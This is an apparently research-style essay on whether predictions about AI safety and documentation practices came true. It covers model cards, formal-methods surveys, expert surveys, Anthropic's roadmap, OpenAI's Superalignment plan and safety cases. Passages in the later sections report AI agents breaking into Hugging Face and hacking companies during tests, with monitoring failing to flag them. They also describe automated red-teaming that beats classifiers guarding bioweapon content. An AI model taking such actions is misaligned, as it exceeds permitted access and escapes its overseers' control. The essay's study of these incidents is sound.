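Hugging Face is a poor place to study the most capable models because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't let the public download theirs. The main count for these companies is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. It scores each company out of 100, with one point for each kind of information the company discloses, such as where its training data came from.

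The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and about 40 in December 2025. These averages are hard to compare because the organisers changed their methods. In 2023 they searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and companies disclosed information they had not published before. In 2025 they revised the indicators and scored a different set of companies. Scores within one edition are easier to compare. In 2025, IBM scored 95 while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, so even large companies did not share a common standard.

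Some major models were released without a card. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model was not at the frontier of capability. A count at the end of that year would have included Google's card, even though people who started using Gemini 2.5 Pro in the first three weeks did so without one.

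Other cards have grown much longer. A system card covers a model together with the safeguards around it, and Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published in May 2025, ran to about 120 pages. System cards include material that few people expected in 2018, such as tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons or tries to deceive users and, more recently, interpretability results.

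A system card gives specialists much more to check than a two-page card could, but it is less useful for the comparison that Mitchell and colleagues wanted. A software company choosing among four models would have to read some 500 pages, and each developer runs different tests and reports them differently. By the standard of 2018, these documents cover dangers in depth but often contain little about how well the model works for different groups of people.

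### Legal duties

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, show it to regulators on request, and give a version to companies that build products with the model. The code of practice provides a form for this. Most of the information can stay confidential, but developers must publish a summary of their training content. Models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt from much of this unless they are among the most capable, so the law does little to improve most of the model cards on Hugging Face.

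California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is closer to the original idea because it requires publication. A developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a report covering matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers can include all of this in a model card or system card. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

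Chae and colleagues point out that the duties to disclose safety risks mainly apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations in the EU or 10²⁶ in California. Only large companies can afford to train models at that scale. These laws bring documentation to level 3 for the most capable models, but they focus on capabilities, training and severe risks. A developer can comply without reporting how often its model fails for older men.

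### Whether cards change anyone's decisions

Mitchell and colleagues wanted model cards to help people choose and use models better. The number of cards published doesn't measure whether they do, and there is surprisingly little other evidence.

In the best experiment, by Liang and colleagues, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The researchers compared the change in these models' downloads between the three weeks before and the three weeks after with the change for 92 similar models that got no new card. This helps separate the effect of the cards from growth that would have happened anyway.

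Liang and colleagues added the model cards in two batches. Weekly downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% in the comparison group. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison group did not change significantly. The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation is weak, because they uploaded the batches only a week apart and Thanksgiving fell within three weeks of both. With only 16 models in the second batch, one or two that happened to become popular could have produced its rise.

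Downloads are also an unreliable measure of a card's success. The sample card for the smile detector included a warning against using the detector to judge emotions. If a company read the warning and chose a different program, the card would have been useful but would have reduced downloads. A card that made a model sound attractive could increase downloads without improving anyone's decisions.

Other studies have looked at different people or different outcomes. The 2022 study that found low adoption also tested a tool that prompts developers to complete their cards. The 16 participants, who were writing cards rather than reading them, documented their models better with it. Erfan and colleagues mention research by Crisan and colleagues on whether interactive cards help readers understand a model and how the cards affect trust. That research is closer to the question, but a reader can understand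 a card and still choose a model on price.

Researchers could fairly easily test directly whether the breakdowns in model cards affect buyers' choices. They could ask 200 people who buy software for hospitals to choose between two models, one of which works badly for older patients. Half would get cards with results by age, and the other half would get cards with only the averages. If both groups chose the worse model equally often, the breakdown would be of little use to these buyers. Mitchell and colleagues listed research on how people interpret and use cards as future work.

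### Level and depth

The table gives levels as of December 2026.

| Claim | Kind of statement | Deadline | Level reached | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru and colleagues, 2018: every dataset should have a datasheet | Recommendation | None | About 2 for dataset documentation in some form | Often complete for popular datasets, seldom for others |
| Gebru and colleagues, 2020: people will write datasheets only if they fit existing workflows | Forecast | None | Not about level; looks right so far | Automatic text defeats part of the purpose |
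| Bender and Friedman, 2018: most writing on language technology should include data statements | Recommendation | None | Unclear, as these counts don't cover research papers | Unknown |
| Mitchell and colleagues, 2018: developers should release models with cards | Recommendation | None | 3 for the most capable models, 2 for other popular ones | Mostly shallow, with few results by group |
| Mitchell and colleagues, 2018: if cards become standard, users can compare models | Conditional | None | Condition met for popular models | Comparison is still difficult |
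| Mitchell and colleagues, 2018: standardisation is unlikely to prevent misleading cards | Forecast | "Near term" | Not about level; right | Does not apply |

Yang and colleagues found that 86.0% of the cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets had text in all five sections that Hugging Face recommends, compared with 7.9% of the cards for datasets that nobody had downloaded. Even in the top 100, the section on social impact, bias and limitations made up only 2.1% of the text.

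Data statements seem to have spread less than model cards. McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman later wrote *Data Statements From Technical Concept to Community Practice* to "catalyze community uptake", which suggests that uptake had not happened by itself.

The cautious forecast about standardisation has held up best. In 2026, Chae and colleagues still found that developers' own habits shaped the cards and made them hard to compare. Work on a formal standard continues. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026) uses templates from a "zero draft" dated September 2025, seven years after the first model cards. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of the person who writes it, so even a perfect template would not guarantee accuracy. None of these counts involved checking the cards' claims against the models.

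Model cards also competed with at least five other formats from around 2018 that the early papers mention: datasheets, data statements, dataset nutrition labels, IBM's factsheets and an interactive display called Ranking Facts. A funder who correctly expected documentation to spread, but picked one of these six formats at random, would have had a one in six chance of backing the one that became the default for models on Hugging Face. The formats borrowed from one another, so money spent on another format might not have been wasted. But funding tools and templates on the sharing sites would not have required guessing which format would win.

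## Surveys that asked researchers about future adoption

Unlike counts of model cards, which only show what developers did, a survey can record what people expect in advance, including people who would never publish a prediction. In 2020, leading researchers in formal methods, the wider field that includes formal verification, answered questions about how widely their own techniques would spread. Surveys of AI safety researchers have mostly asked what developers should do rather than what they will do.

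### What the leaders of formal methods expected

*The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol) put 30 questions to prominent researchers to mark the 25th anniversary of a conference on industrial uses of formal methods. Of the 170 people invited, 130 (76%) replied, including Tony Hoare and two other Turing Award winners, so the answers probably represent the invited group well. But the organisers chose that group for its achievements in formal methods, so researchers who had given up on the field early were unlikely to be invited.

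Ninety percent of respondents expected formal methods to "eventually spread more widely in industry", with 37.7% answering "definitely" and 52.3% "probably". Another 6.9% said "probably not", and nobody said "definitely not". Only 3.1% called the impact so far on industrial software development a success, while 63.8% called it a partial success and 29.2% a partial failure.

The forecast made by the 90% would be very hard to prove wrong, because "eventually" has no deadline and one more company using the methods than in 2020 would arguably count as "more widely". The forecast could also come true just because the profession grew. Suppose 200,000 of 20 million programmers used formal methods in 2020. If the number of programmers rose by a tenth and the share using the methods stayed at 1%, there would be 20,000 more users.

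The forecast is even safer because people disagree about what counts as a formal method. Garavel and colleagues included simple automatic checks, such as a compiler's check that a program doesn't add a number to a name, while some respondents included only mathematical proofs. One respondent said that successful tools usually get a new name to avoid the stigma of the term "formal method". An advocate could therefore count successes that a sceptic would credit to ordinary programming tools.

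The respondents disagreed about who the future users would be. Of the answers, 42.3% named mainstream software engineers and 43.8% named a small number of skilled experts. Most of the rest expected both, with many engineers using the tools lightly and a few experts using them heavily. This disagreement matters more to a funder than the 90% figure, because a few experts using proofs in critical components would be much like the situation in 2020.

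### The breakthrough question

The only question with deadlines was whether formal methods would have a "major breakthrough". The deadlines below are measured from June 2020, when the experts answered.

| Answer | Share | Number of people | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 2 years | 0.0% | 0 | June 2022 |
| Within 5 years | 12.3% | 16 | June 2025 |
| Within 10 years | 17.7% | 23 | June 2030 |
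| Within 25 years | 6.9% | 9 | June 2045 |
| Not really | 33.8% | 44 | None |
| No answer | 29.2% | 38 | None |

The best candidate for a breakthrough since then is AI that can write difficult proofs for a computer to check, which was clearly working by 2026. If that counts, the 23 respondents who chose ten years were the most accurate, the 16 who chose five were slightly too early, and the 44 who expected no breakthrough were wrong. Only 30% of respondents had expected a breakthrough within ten years.

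The sceptics can reasonably argue that the breakthrough happened in AI rather than in formal methods, and nobody had defined the term. Some of them were also thinking about uptake. Ten comments predicted gradual progress towards widespread use, and five pointed to outside factors such as a "cultural barrier". They may yet be right about uptake, since most software still ships without proofs.

Many respondents correctly expected AI to matter, though they predicted the direction of progress better than its timing. When Garavel and colleagues asked whether alternatives such as AI or quantum computing would replace formal methods, 93% said probably or definitely not. In 38 of the 72 comments, respondents said that AI and formal methods could strengthen each other. One respondent had already seen theorem provers that learned from human-written proofs.

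### Explanations for slow uptake

The experts could choose up to 12 of 18 possible obstacles to wider use in industry. These are the seven they chose most often and three they chose less often.

| Obstacle | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Engineers lack proper training | 71.5% |
| Academic tools have limitations and lack professional maintenance | 66.9% |
| The methods don't fit properly into industrial design work | 66.9% |
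| The methods are hard to learn | 63.8% |
| Developers are reluctant to change how they work | 62.3% |
| Managers don't know about the methods | 57.7% |
| Many companies pay too little attention to quality and security | 56.2% |
| The methods cost too much, with no perceived immediate benefit | 26.9% |
| Other ways of improving software work better | 13.1% |
| The methods address the wrong problems | 7.7% |

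The experts attributed four of the top seven obstacles to engineers, managers or companies, but they also criticized their own field. Two thirds complained about academic tools, and in a separate question 66.9% agreed that most academic researchers put too little effort into making tools usable and robust. Many added that universities reward new publications rather than software maintenance, which shifts some of the blame to their employers.

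In that separate question, 53.8% also agreed that researchers focus too much on the hardest problems and neglect "real world" issues, although only 7.7% said that the methods address the wrong problems. The two answers can be consistent, since a problem may be relevant but too narrow, and 36.9% said that formal methods deal with only a small part of all relevant problems. Still, the 7.7% figure alone would make the experts seem far more satisfied with their choice of problems than they were.

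The experts gave much less weight to the possibility that most companies don't need proofs, as Hill argued in 1979 and Hoare's 1996 paper suggested. Lack of training is also an incomplete explanation, because if proofs saved most companies money, those companies would have a good reason to train their engineers.

Some evidence supports the experts' view, however. Garavel and colleagues cite a survey of 31 people at nine aerospace organisations, where the three main barriers also came from education, tools and the industrial environment. Companies may also underinvest in training if the benefits arrive late. Only 15.4% of the experts thought formal methods were immediately profitable, while 58.5% thought they paid off in the medium and long term. One said that the benefits "cannot be quantified clearly", which would make it hard for a manager to justify the cost of even a sound investment.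 Researchers could help settle this with a trial that gives free training to engineers at some companies, then check two years later whether they used proofs more than engineers at similar companies.

### Intending to use a technique

Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2020), in *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering*, surveyed a broader group. They advertised an online questionnaire in professional groups and on mailing lists between August 2017 and March 2019, and 216 people answered. About half had used formal methods as engineers or consultants. Respondents reported where and how they had used the methods and how they intended to use them in future. In each named industry, more people intended to use the methods than had used them before, and the increase was in industrial rather than academic jobs.

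The wording may explain at least part of this increase. The questionnaire asked for the fields in which people had "mainly" used formal methods, but for all the fields in which they intended to use them. An engineer who had used them mainly on trains and occasionally on medical devices, and planned no change, could tick one field for the past and two for the future.

The answers about frequency are also hard to interpret, because people could say only whether they intended to use a method less often, as often or more often than in the past. Someone who had used it once in the past five years and planned to use it twice in the next five would give the same answer as someone who planned to start using it every day.

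Intent is weak evidence of use even when the survey questions are good. Intending to use a method is easy, but an engineer often needs a manager's permission, a budget and colleagues who can read the result. Gleirscher and Marmsoler cite research in which developers' intentions depended partly on whether their organisation required a method and what their colleagues thought of it. Their own respondents were also volunteers. They estimated that their advertisements could have reached up to 20,000 people, about 1% of whom replied. The respondents' strongest motive for using formal methods was private interest.

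Suppose 60 of 100 engineers say they will use proofs more often and the other 40 expect no change. Three years later, 15 are using proofs more, and 25, whose employers had switched to other tools, are using them less. The survey would have suggested that use would rise, but it fell. Detecting this would require questioning the same people again, and Gleirscher and Marmsoler questioned theirs only once.

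They compared their results with a 1993 British survey by Austin and Parkin, which received 111 responses. The results were similar for obstacles but not for intent. People still struggled with the notation and the mathematics, and organisations still resisted changes to their processes, but tools had improved. The toughest obstacle in the newer survey, which Austin and Parkin had not mentioned, was scalability, meaning whether the methods can cope with large systems. If some obstacles last for 25 years, funders should be wary of forecasts that assume they will soon disappear.

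People who had used a method in practice were more worried about scalability than those who hadn't. Depending on the method, 60% to 75% of practitioners called scalability a tough challenge, compared with 53% to 61% of non-practitioners. Gleirscher and Marmsoler also report that non-practitioners worried more about skills and education, but their figures for individual methods, which range from 42% to 50% for non-practitioners and from 36% to 59% for practitioners, don't clearly show this.

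Respondents with more experience of a method were more likely to intend to use it again, and those with none were very reluctant to use it. Training people in a method might make them want to use it, but it is equally possible that people who dislike a method stop using it and so never gain much experience.

### What AI safety researchers were asked

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known survey about safety practices at AI companies. The survey asked experts what "AGI labs" should do, but it contains no forecasts of adoption. AGI labs are companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. In spring 2023, the researchers invited 92 experts to rate 50 statements. Of the 51 who responded,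 98% agreed that the companies should carry out red teaming, and the same share supported outside audits of models.

Both practices have since spread, but the survey would have been little help in predicting this. Red teaming was already common at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in 2023, and the experts agreed with nearly every statement. The 50 statements averaged 1.39 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Even the least popular, that companies should notify one another before deploying powerful models, scored 0.4. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the statements' abstract wording increased agreement, which is plausible for a term as loose as "red teaming".

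They also suggest that some experts may have given the statement about notifying other companies a low score because they thought it wasn't feasible. If so, the scores mix what experts wanted with what they expected. Agreement about what companies should do also doesn't commit the companies to doing it. In July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported an institute's grades for nine AI companies. Their weakest area was preventing AI from threatening humanity's existence. The institute has long campaigned for strong action on such risks, so its standards may be stricter than most.

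Surveys about research priorities are closer to what funders have to decide, but they also leave out adoption. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan et al., 2025) asked 53 experts to rate 105 research areas from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability. An area was important if solving its main problems "and implementing the resulting solutions" would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm. It was tractable if $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Experts therefore rated importance as if the solutions would be used, and tractability covered only research progress.

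O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score. Tests of whether AI could help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons scored 20.2, and monitoring AI agents scored 19.7. Suppose, for illustration, that developers had a 40% chance of using the results of the weapons research and an 80% chance of using the monitoring research. Multiplying by those chances gives 8.1 and 15.8, which would make monitoring the much better choice. The ratings are too crude for this to be a real estimate of value, but differences in uptake could easily matter more than small differences in promise.

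The scores are also unstable. The top-ranked area, predicting which abilities emerge as models grow, received three importance ratings, all 5s. If one had been a 3, the area would have dropped to sixth. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited researchers who had led important papers in each area and encouraged people to rate only areas they knew. This gave them informed answers, but many people may have been rating their own specialities. Because the survey was anonymous, nobody can check whether they rated them too highly.

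The more recent *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* found quite different priorities. In it, 59 people due to attend a summit in February 2026 answered questions about risks to humanity's survival and how to allocate resources. Only 15% included technical safety research among their three choices for the fields that most needed significantly more resources, placing it tenth of 14. Advocacy and policy ranked highest. Respondents may have thought technical research already had enough money, so the low ranking doesn't show that they considered it useless. Critics objected that the organisers had invited people with similar views, and one guessed that those invited represented about 30% of thinking in the field.

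These leaders did make forecasts about AI itself, and half of them thought AGI was at least 50% likely by 2033. The organisers defined AGI by whether machines could do most jobs, and told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". That instruction suits a question about AGI, but a survey about safety techniques would need to ask about adoption rather than feasibility.

Researchers' enthusiasm hasn't reliably predicted adoption either. In interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), AI safety researchers were most excited about mechanistic interpretability, governance research and black-box evaluations, which test a model using only its inputs and outputs. Developers now run black-box evaluations routinely, but in 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up fully reverse-engineering models as its main aim. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*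 combines the views of dozens of researchers, but it too is about what people should study.

### Comparing inventors with outsiders

No published survey seems to have asked the inventors of a safety technique and a group of outsiders the same question about its future uptake. Comparing their answers would show whether inventors are more optimistic, and checking the answers later would show which group was more accurate. Inventors could be more accurate because they may know about customers or technical progress that outsiders haven't heard of.

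The closest substitute is a comparison by Schuett and colleagues between staff of AI companies and other experts. Company staff agreed more strongly with the 50 practices, averaging 1.54, compared with 1.36 for people in civil society and 1.16 for academics. This is mildly encouraging for uptake because company staff would have to carry out the practices. But the comparison included only 25 company staff and 13 people in each of the other groups. Company staff also seemed less keen on some of the more demanding practices. They averaged 1.4 on pausing development after finding dangerous capabilities, compared with 1.9 for the other respondents, though this difference was not statistically significant.

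The Forecasting Research Institute already runs a panel that could make the comparison, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel described in *Introducing LEAP*. It collects forecasts from AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good forecasting record. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* lists topics such as catastrophes, losses from cybercrime and whether a major government will restrict the release of a model, but not the adoption of safety techniques.

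A question about adoption would need careful wording. In one LEAP question, experts estimated what share of the panel would later say that AI progress had most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. The institute first reported their average answer, 23%, as a probability, then corrected its report after readers objected. An adoption question could avoid this problem by asking, for example, "What is the probability that at least three of the five AI developers with the highest revenue will use activation probes to monitor all their public models by 31 December 2029?" The panel could ask people who developed such probes, engineers at companies that might use them, and superforecasters, then compare their answers with what had happened by 2030.

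## Company safety plans with dates attached

Since February 2026, Anthropic has published a list of safety goals, each with a target date, so readers can check whether Anthropic met them on time. The surveys rarely allowed this kind of check. Most of the goals describe what Anthropic's own staff will do, so they are more like a schedule than a prediction of how widely a technique will spread.

### Anthropic's roadmap, goal by goal

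Anthropic calls the list its Frontier Safety Roadmap. The company hopes that public deadlines will push its departments to cooperate and that other developers will publish goals of their own. It can change a goal at any time, but says it will "strive to avoid" weakening one simply because it couldn't carry it out. Anthropic keeps the old wording available in *Previous goals*.

| Goal | Date set | Target date | Stated confidence | Outcome by 5 December 2026 |
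|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and start one to three ambitious security projects | 19 February 2026 | 1 April 2026 | High | Met by 2 April |
| Write an internal report on keeping customers' data | 19 February 2026 | 1 April 2026 | High | Met on 29 March |
| List the parts and costs of an extremely secure research environment | 2 April 2026 | 15 May 2026 | Not listed | Postponed to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
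| Build a prototype that proves which model produced an output | 2 April 2026 | 30 September 2026 | Not listed | Met, under a looser description |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | 19 February 2026 | 1 July 2026 | Not listed | Met with a document dated June |
| Check training and audit models against Claude's constitution | 19 February 2026 | 1 October 2026 | High for some parts, moderate for others | Partly met, then retired |
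| Build a red-teaming method at least as good as outside testers | 19 February 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | Recorded as met on 6 October |
| Automate investigations of attacks | By May 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Not listed | Pending |
| Record and monitor all critical AI development inside the company | By May 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Not listed | Pending |
| Complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements | By May 2026 | 1 July 2027 | Not listed | Pending, with two areas added in October |
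| Propose how governments can support embedded evaluators | 19 October 2026 | 15 December 2026 | Not listed | Pending |
| Propose ways to control the pace of AI development, or explain why not | 19 October 2026 | 15 January 2027 | Not listed | Pending |

Anthropic says it wholly or broadly met six of the seven goals it has closed, one of them after a postponement. That is a much better record than Hoare's on his deadlines for verified software, but some of these goals were easy to meet because writing a report and starting a project are almost entirely within a company's control. Anthropic can meet the last goal in the table either by making a proposal or by explaining why it decided against one.

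The delayed goal was part of a plan to find out how much extreme security would slow down work. Ten days before the deadline, Anthropic postponed it by four and a half months so that staff could work on more urgent security improvements. This may well have been the right decision, but a forecast that the list would be ready by 15 May would have been wrong. The company later built trial versions of the secure environment but gave little attention to physical security, which the original goal had included.

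The prototype was meant to let Anthropic detect secret changes by an attacker to one of its models. It checks that an output comes from a particular set of weights, the numbers that define a model. Anthropic first called this "provable inference" but now prefers "inference verification", because it thinks proof is only one of several ways to get enough assurance. The company has begun signing all the text that its models produce internally, which has caught one harmless fault. Someone counting uses of mathematical proof in AI safety might have included the project in April, but would now need to check whether it uses proof.

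The goal most informative about interpretability concerned Claude's constitution, a document describing how Anthropic wants its models to behave. The company planned to audit models against the constitution, using interpretability wherever it revealed something that behaviour alone did not. It had moderate confidence in the interpretability parts and high confidence in the rest. All its recent system cards included interpretability evidence, and the shortfall was in a high-confidence part. Anthropic had promised to test its arguments about alignment thoroughly, including on models deliberately trained to misbehave, but it did less of this than it had intended.

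Anthropic also tried a new check on whether its training data fitted the constitution. The check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so the company stopped running it routinely. That was a good reason to drop it, but an advocate who had predicted that the check would become standard practice would still have been wrong, even at Anthropic.

Seven closed goals are far too few to measure calibration. Nobody can tell from them whether "moderate confidence" at Anthropic means 50% or 80%.

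### How Anthropic judged its red-teaming goal

Anthropic's public models have classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. Through a bug bounty, the company pays outsiders who find ways around the classifiers. In February 2026, it set a goal of building an internal method, focused on chemical and biological weapons, that could match or exceed the combined ability of its hundreds of bounty participants. The plan included a report on whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those from the bounty. Anthropic had a technical approach in mind but warned that progress on a research problem is hard to predict.

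The company then built an automated system and compared it with bounties it ran between 20 April and 11 September. The test made 24 comparisons, using eight questions that the classifiers were supposed to block and three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 comparisons and tied in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks or months. Anthropic judged that this met the goal and recorded it as complete on 6 October, almost three months early.

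This is good evidence that the system works. Anthropic had published the criterion more than seven months earlier, and 23 wins out of 24 is a clear result. But the comparisons were not independent, because they reused the same eight questions, and a system that is good at one question will probably beat people on it all three times.

The result also leaves part of the goal unsettled. The reported test covered biological weapons, but the goal also mentioned chemical weapons. And the best submission on a question may not measure what hundreds of people can find together. If they found 40 ways past a classifier, a machine that found one better way would win the comparison, but engineers who fixed only that one would leave the other 40 open. Anthropic has promised a longer account, which may clear this up.

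Anthropic set the goal, built the system, ran the comparison and decided that it had succeeded. In the foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), its president, Daniela Amodei, writes of the company's progress that "I wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith." An outside evaluator could repeat the test with new questions, but the company's rules do not seem to call for this. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers external review in its chapter on risk reports, not in its chapter on the roadmap. There are some internal checks. All full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its mission, can read the complete roadmap, including the parts left out of the public version. The Trust also comments on the company's yearly assessment of itself.

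Critics think too much still depends on trusting Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the roadmap contains "public goals" rather than commitments, and that Anthropic decides for itself whether its safety arguments are good enough. The policy behind the roadmap also changes often, with new versions taking effect on 29 April, 26 May and 8 July 2026. Dated archives make these changes visible, which is an advantage over most predictions by advocates of formal verification, but a reader still has to decide whether to score the first or last version of a goal.

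### OpenAI's Superalignment plan

*Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI's best-known safety plan with a deadline, announced a team that would try to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) within four years. The team would first build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one, then use large amounts of computing power to have it work on the problem. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. It said the effort was "not guaranteed to succeed", and that a solution would have to convince the machine learning and safety community, including people outside the company.

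The team lasted about ten months. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining staff of about 25 to other work. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team who said that it never received anything close to the promised share and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. The sources were anonymous and some may have had grievances, but Leike also said publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions.

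Even OpenAI's promise of 20%, which sounds precise, was hard to score. One source said the team never learned how to calculate it. If the promised share came to 200 units of computing power over four years, an even pace would have given the team 50 units in the first year. But 10 units might have been on schedule if OpenAI had planned to deliver most of the computing power in the fourth year. The question became largely irrelevant when OpenAI closed the team.

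The July 2027 deadline for the research goal has not yet passed, and OpenAI said it expected many teams to contribute. The automated researcher now looks much closer than it did in 2024. Anthropic considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate the work of large teams of top researchers in some fields. There is no comparable sign that anyone is about to convince the safety community that superintelligence alignment is solved.

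The plan lost its staff and computing power long before anyone could tell whether the science would work. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever was the only team member with enough influence to argue for its share of computing power, and he lost that influence after voting to dismiss Altman in November 2023. One source said the shortages began before the vote. Either way, expertise in alignment would have helped little in predicting them.

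### Whether other companies follow

Anthropic can tell its own engineers to use its red-teaming system, but it has no such authority over engineers at Google. A funder can therefore learn only a limited amount about wider uptake from the roadmap, even if every outcome in the table is accurate. Suppose Anthropic is certain to adopt a technique, and each of four rivals has a 50% chance of copying it, independently of the others. The chance that at least four of the five companies use it is 5 in 16, or 31%. In practice companies watch one another, so the rivals would probably tend to make the same choice.

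Companies sometimes copy each other's safety practices. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, setting out which protections it would need before building more dangerous models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar policies within a year. A critical essay, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, calls the original "likely a substantial catalyst" for the others but argues that readers wrongly took it as a firm promise to pause. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that all three early policies mentioned outside or board oversight, but only as something to explore.

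The same essay notes that many companies at a 2024 summit in Seoul committed to making a similar policy. The share that published one on time would measure adoption across the industry, which Anthropic's roadmap can't do, but even a high share would be little evidence of whether companies will adopt more demanding techniques.

Such a policy was easy to adopt because a company only had to write a document about itself, in its own words, and had already promised governments that it would. A safety technique that needs new staff, slows down releases or uses a lot of computing power will probably be adopted less widely, unless the law or a customer requires it. Laws have since begun to require frameworks like these. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, covers the models that fall under California's and the EU's rules.

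### Safeguards inside the companies

OpenAI's framework applies to models the company has released, but only "in some cases" to those it uses internally. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, warned that developers often run their most powerful models internally before putting safeguards in place (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). The gap in OpenAI's framework mattered in 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" in that test. Anthropic said that Claude models were running without the monitoring and classifiers used on its public versions when they hacked three companies during tests.

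A company testing how well a model can hack has a legitimate reason to turn some safeguards off, because the model might otherwise refuse to try. That doesn't explain why nobody was monitoring it closely enough, since monitoring need not interfere with the test. Chan thought that missing safeguards may have contributed to some of the incidents, but did not say which.

A company can use a technique on every public model and still leave out the models that pose the greatest risk, which complicates measuring uptake. Under Anthropic's constitution goal, for example, a senior official could let staff use a new model internally for a time before its audit was finished. The goal of monitoring all critical development work, due on 1 January 2027, is partly meant to close this gap.

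The incidents changed company practice faster than any published schedule. By 18 August, about a month after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, it was rewriting its main safety framework and had introduced new monitoring. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the monitoring requires about 20% more computing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives a second reason for the changes, early evidence that its Astra model might have reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. A year earlier, few people would have believed a forecast that OpenAI would soon accept that much extra computing. Chipmakers had reacted in much the same way to the Pentium fault.

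On 30 November 2026, Anthropic delayed its latest model by six weeks to develop more protections (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Dario Amodei said the delay could be longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Outsiders can easily check whether the model is released in January, but they will find it much harder to judge whether the company had good reason to be satisfied.

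### Safety cases

Safety cases would give outsiders more information. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an organised argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and says the argument must be able to stand up to criticism. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as one way for developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough.

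A safety case for a training run might start from the claim that the AI agents will not attack outside computers. The developer would support this with two narrower claims, that the agents can't reach the internet and that monitors would catch them in time if they did. Each claim would come with evidence, such as the results of attempts to break out, and a reviewer could challenge the weakest step. In the Hugging Face incident, both narrower claims would have been false, because the agents reached the internet and the monitoring failed to flag what they were doing.

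On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, these would be full safety cases, a goal OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". It doubted that safety cases for AI could be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to anticipate. OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn its guidelines into a formal practice.

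Strictly, this is a recommendation and a goal. As a forecast that safety cases will become normal for frontier training, it is still unresolved. A scorable version would be, "By 31 December 2028, at least three of the five AI developers with the highest revenue will complete a safety case before every frontier training run, and an outside reviewer will assess each one." Without the requirement for outside review, a company could meet the forecast by writing a long document and approving it itself.

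## Techniques that a search for predictions leaves out

A search for bold predictions about safety techniques will mostly find techniques with vocal advocates. It misses techniques that spread without anyone publicly predicting it, and techniques that people forgot along with the predictions about them. These selection effects can make advocates look better or worse at predicting than they are, depending on who searches.

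### Training from human feedback

Probably the most widely used technique to come out of alignment research is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train systems on tasks for which nobody can write a good scoring formula, such as scrambling an egg. Their method runs three processes side by side:

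- The system acts, for example in a video game, and learns to behave in ways that earn a high score from a second network, the reward model.
- People watch pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and say which they prefer.
- The reward model learns from these choices to predict which clip a person would prefer.

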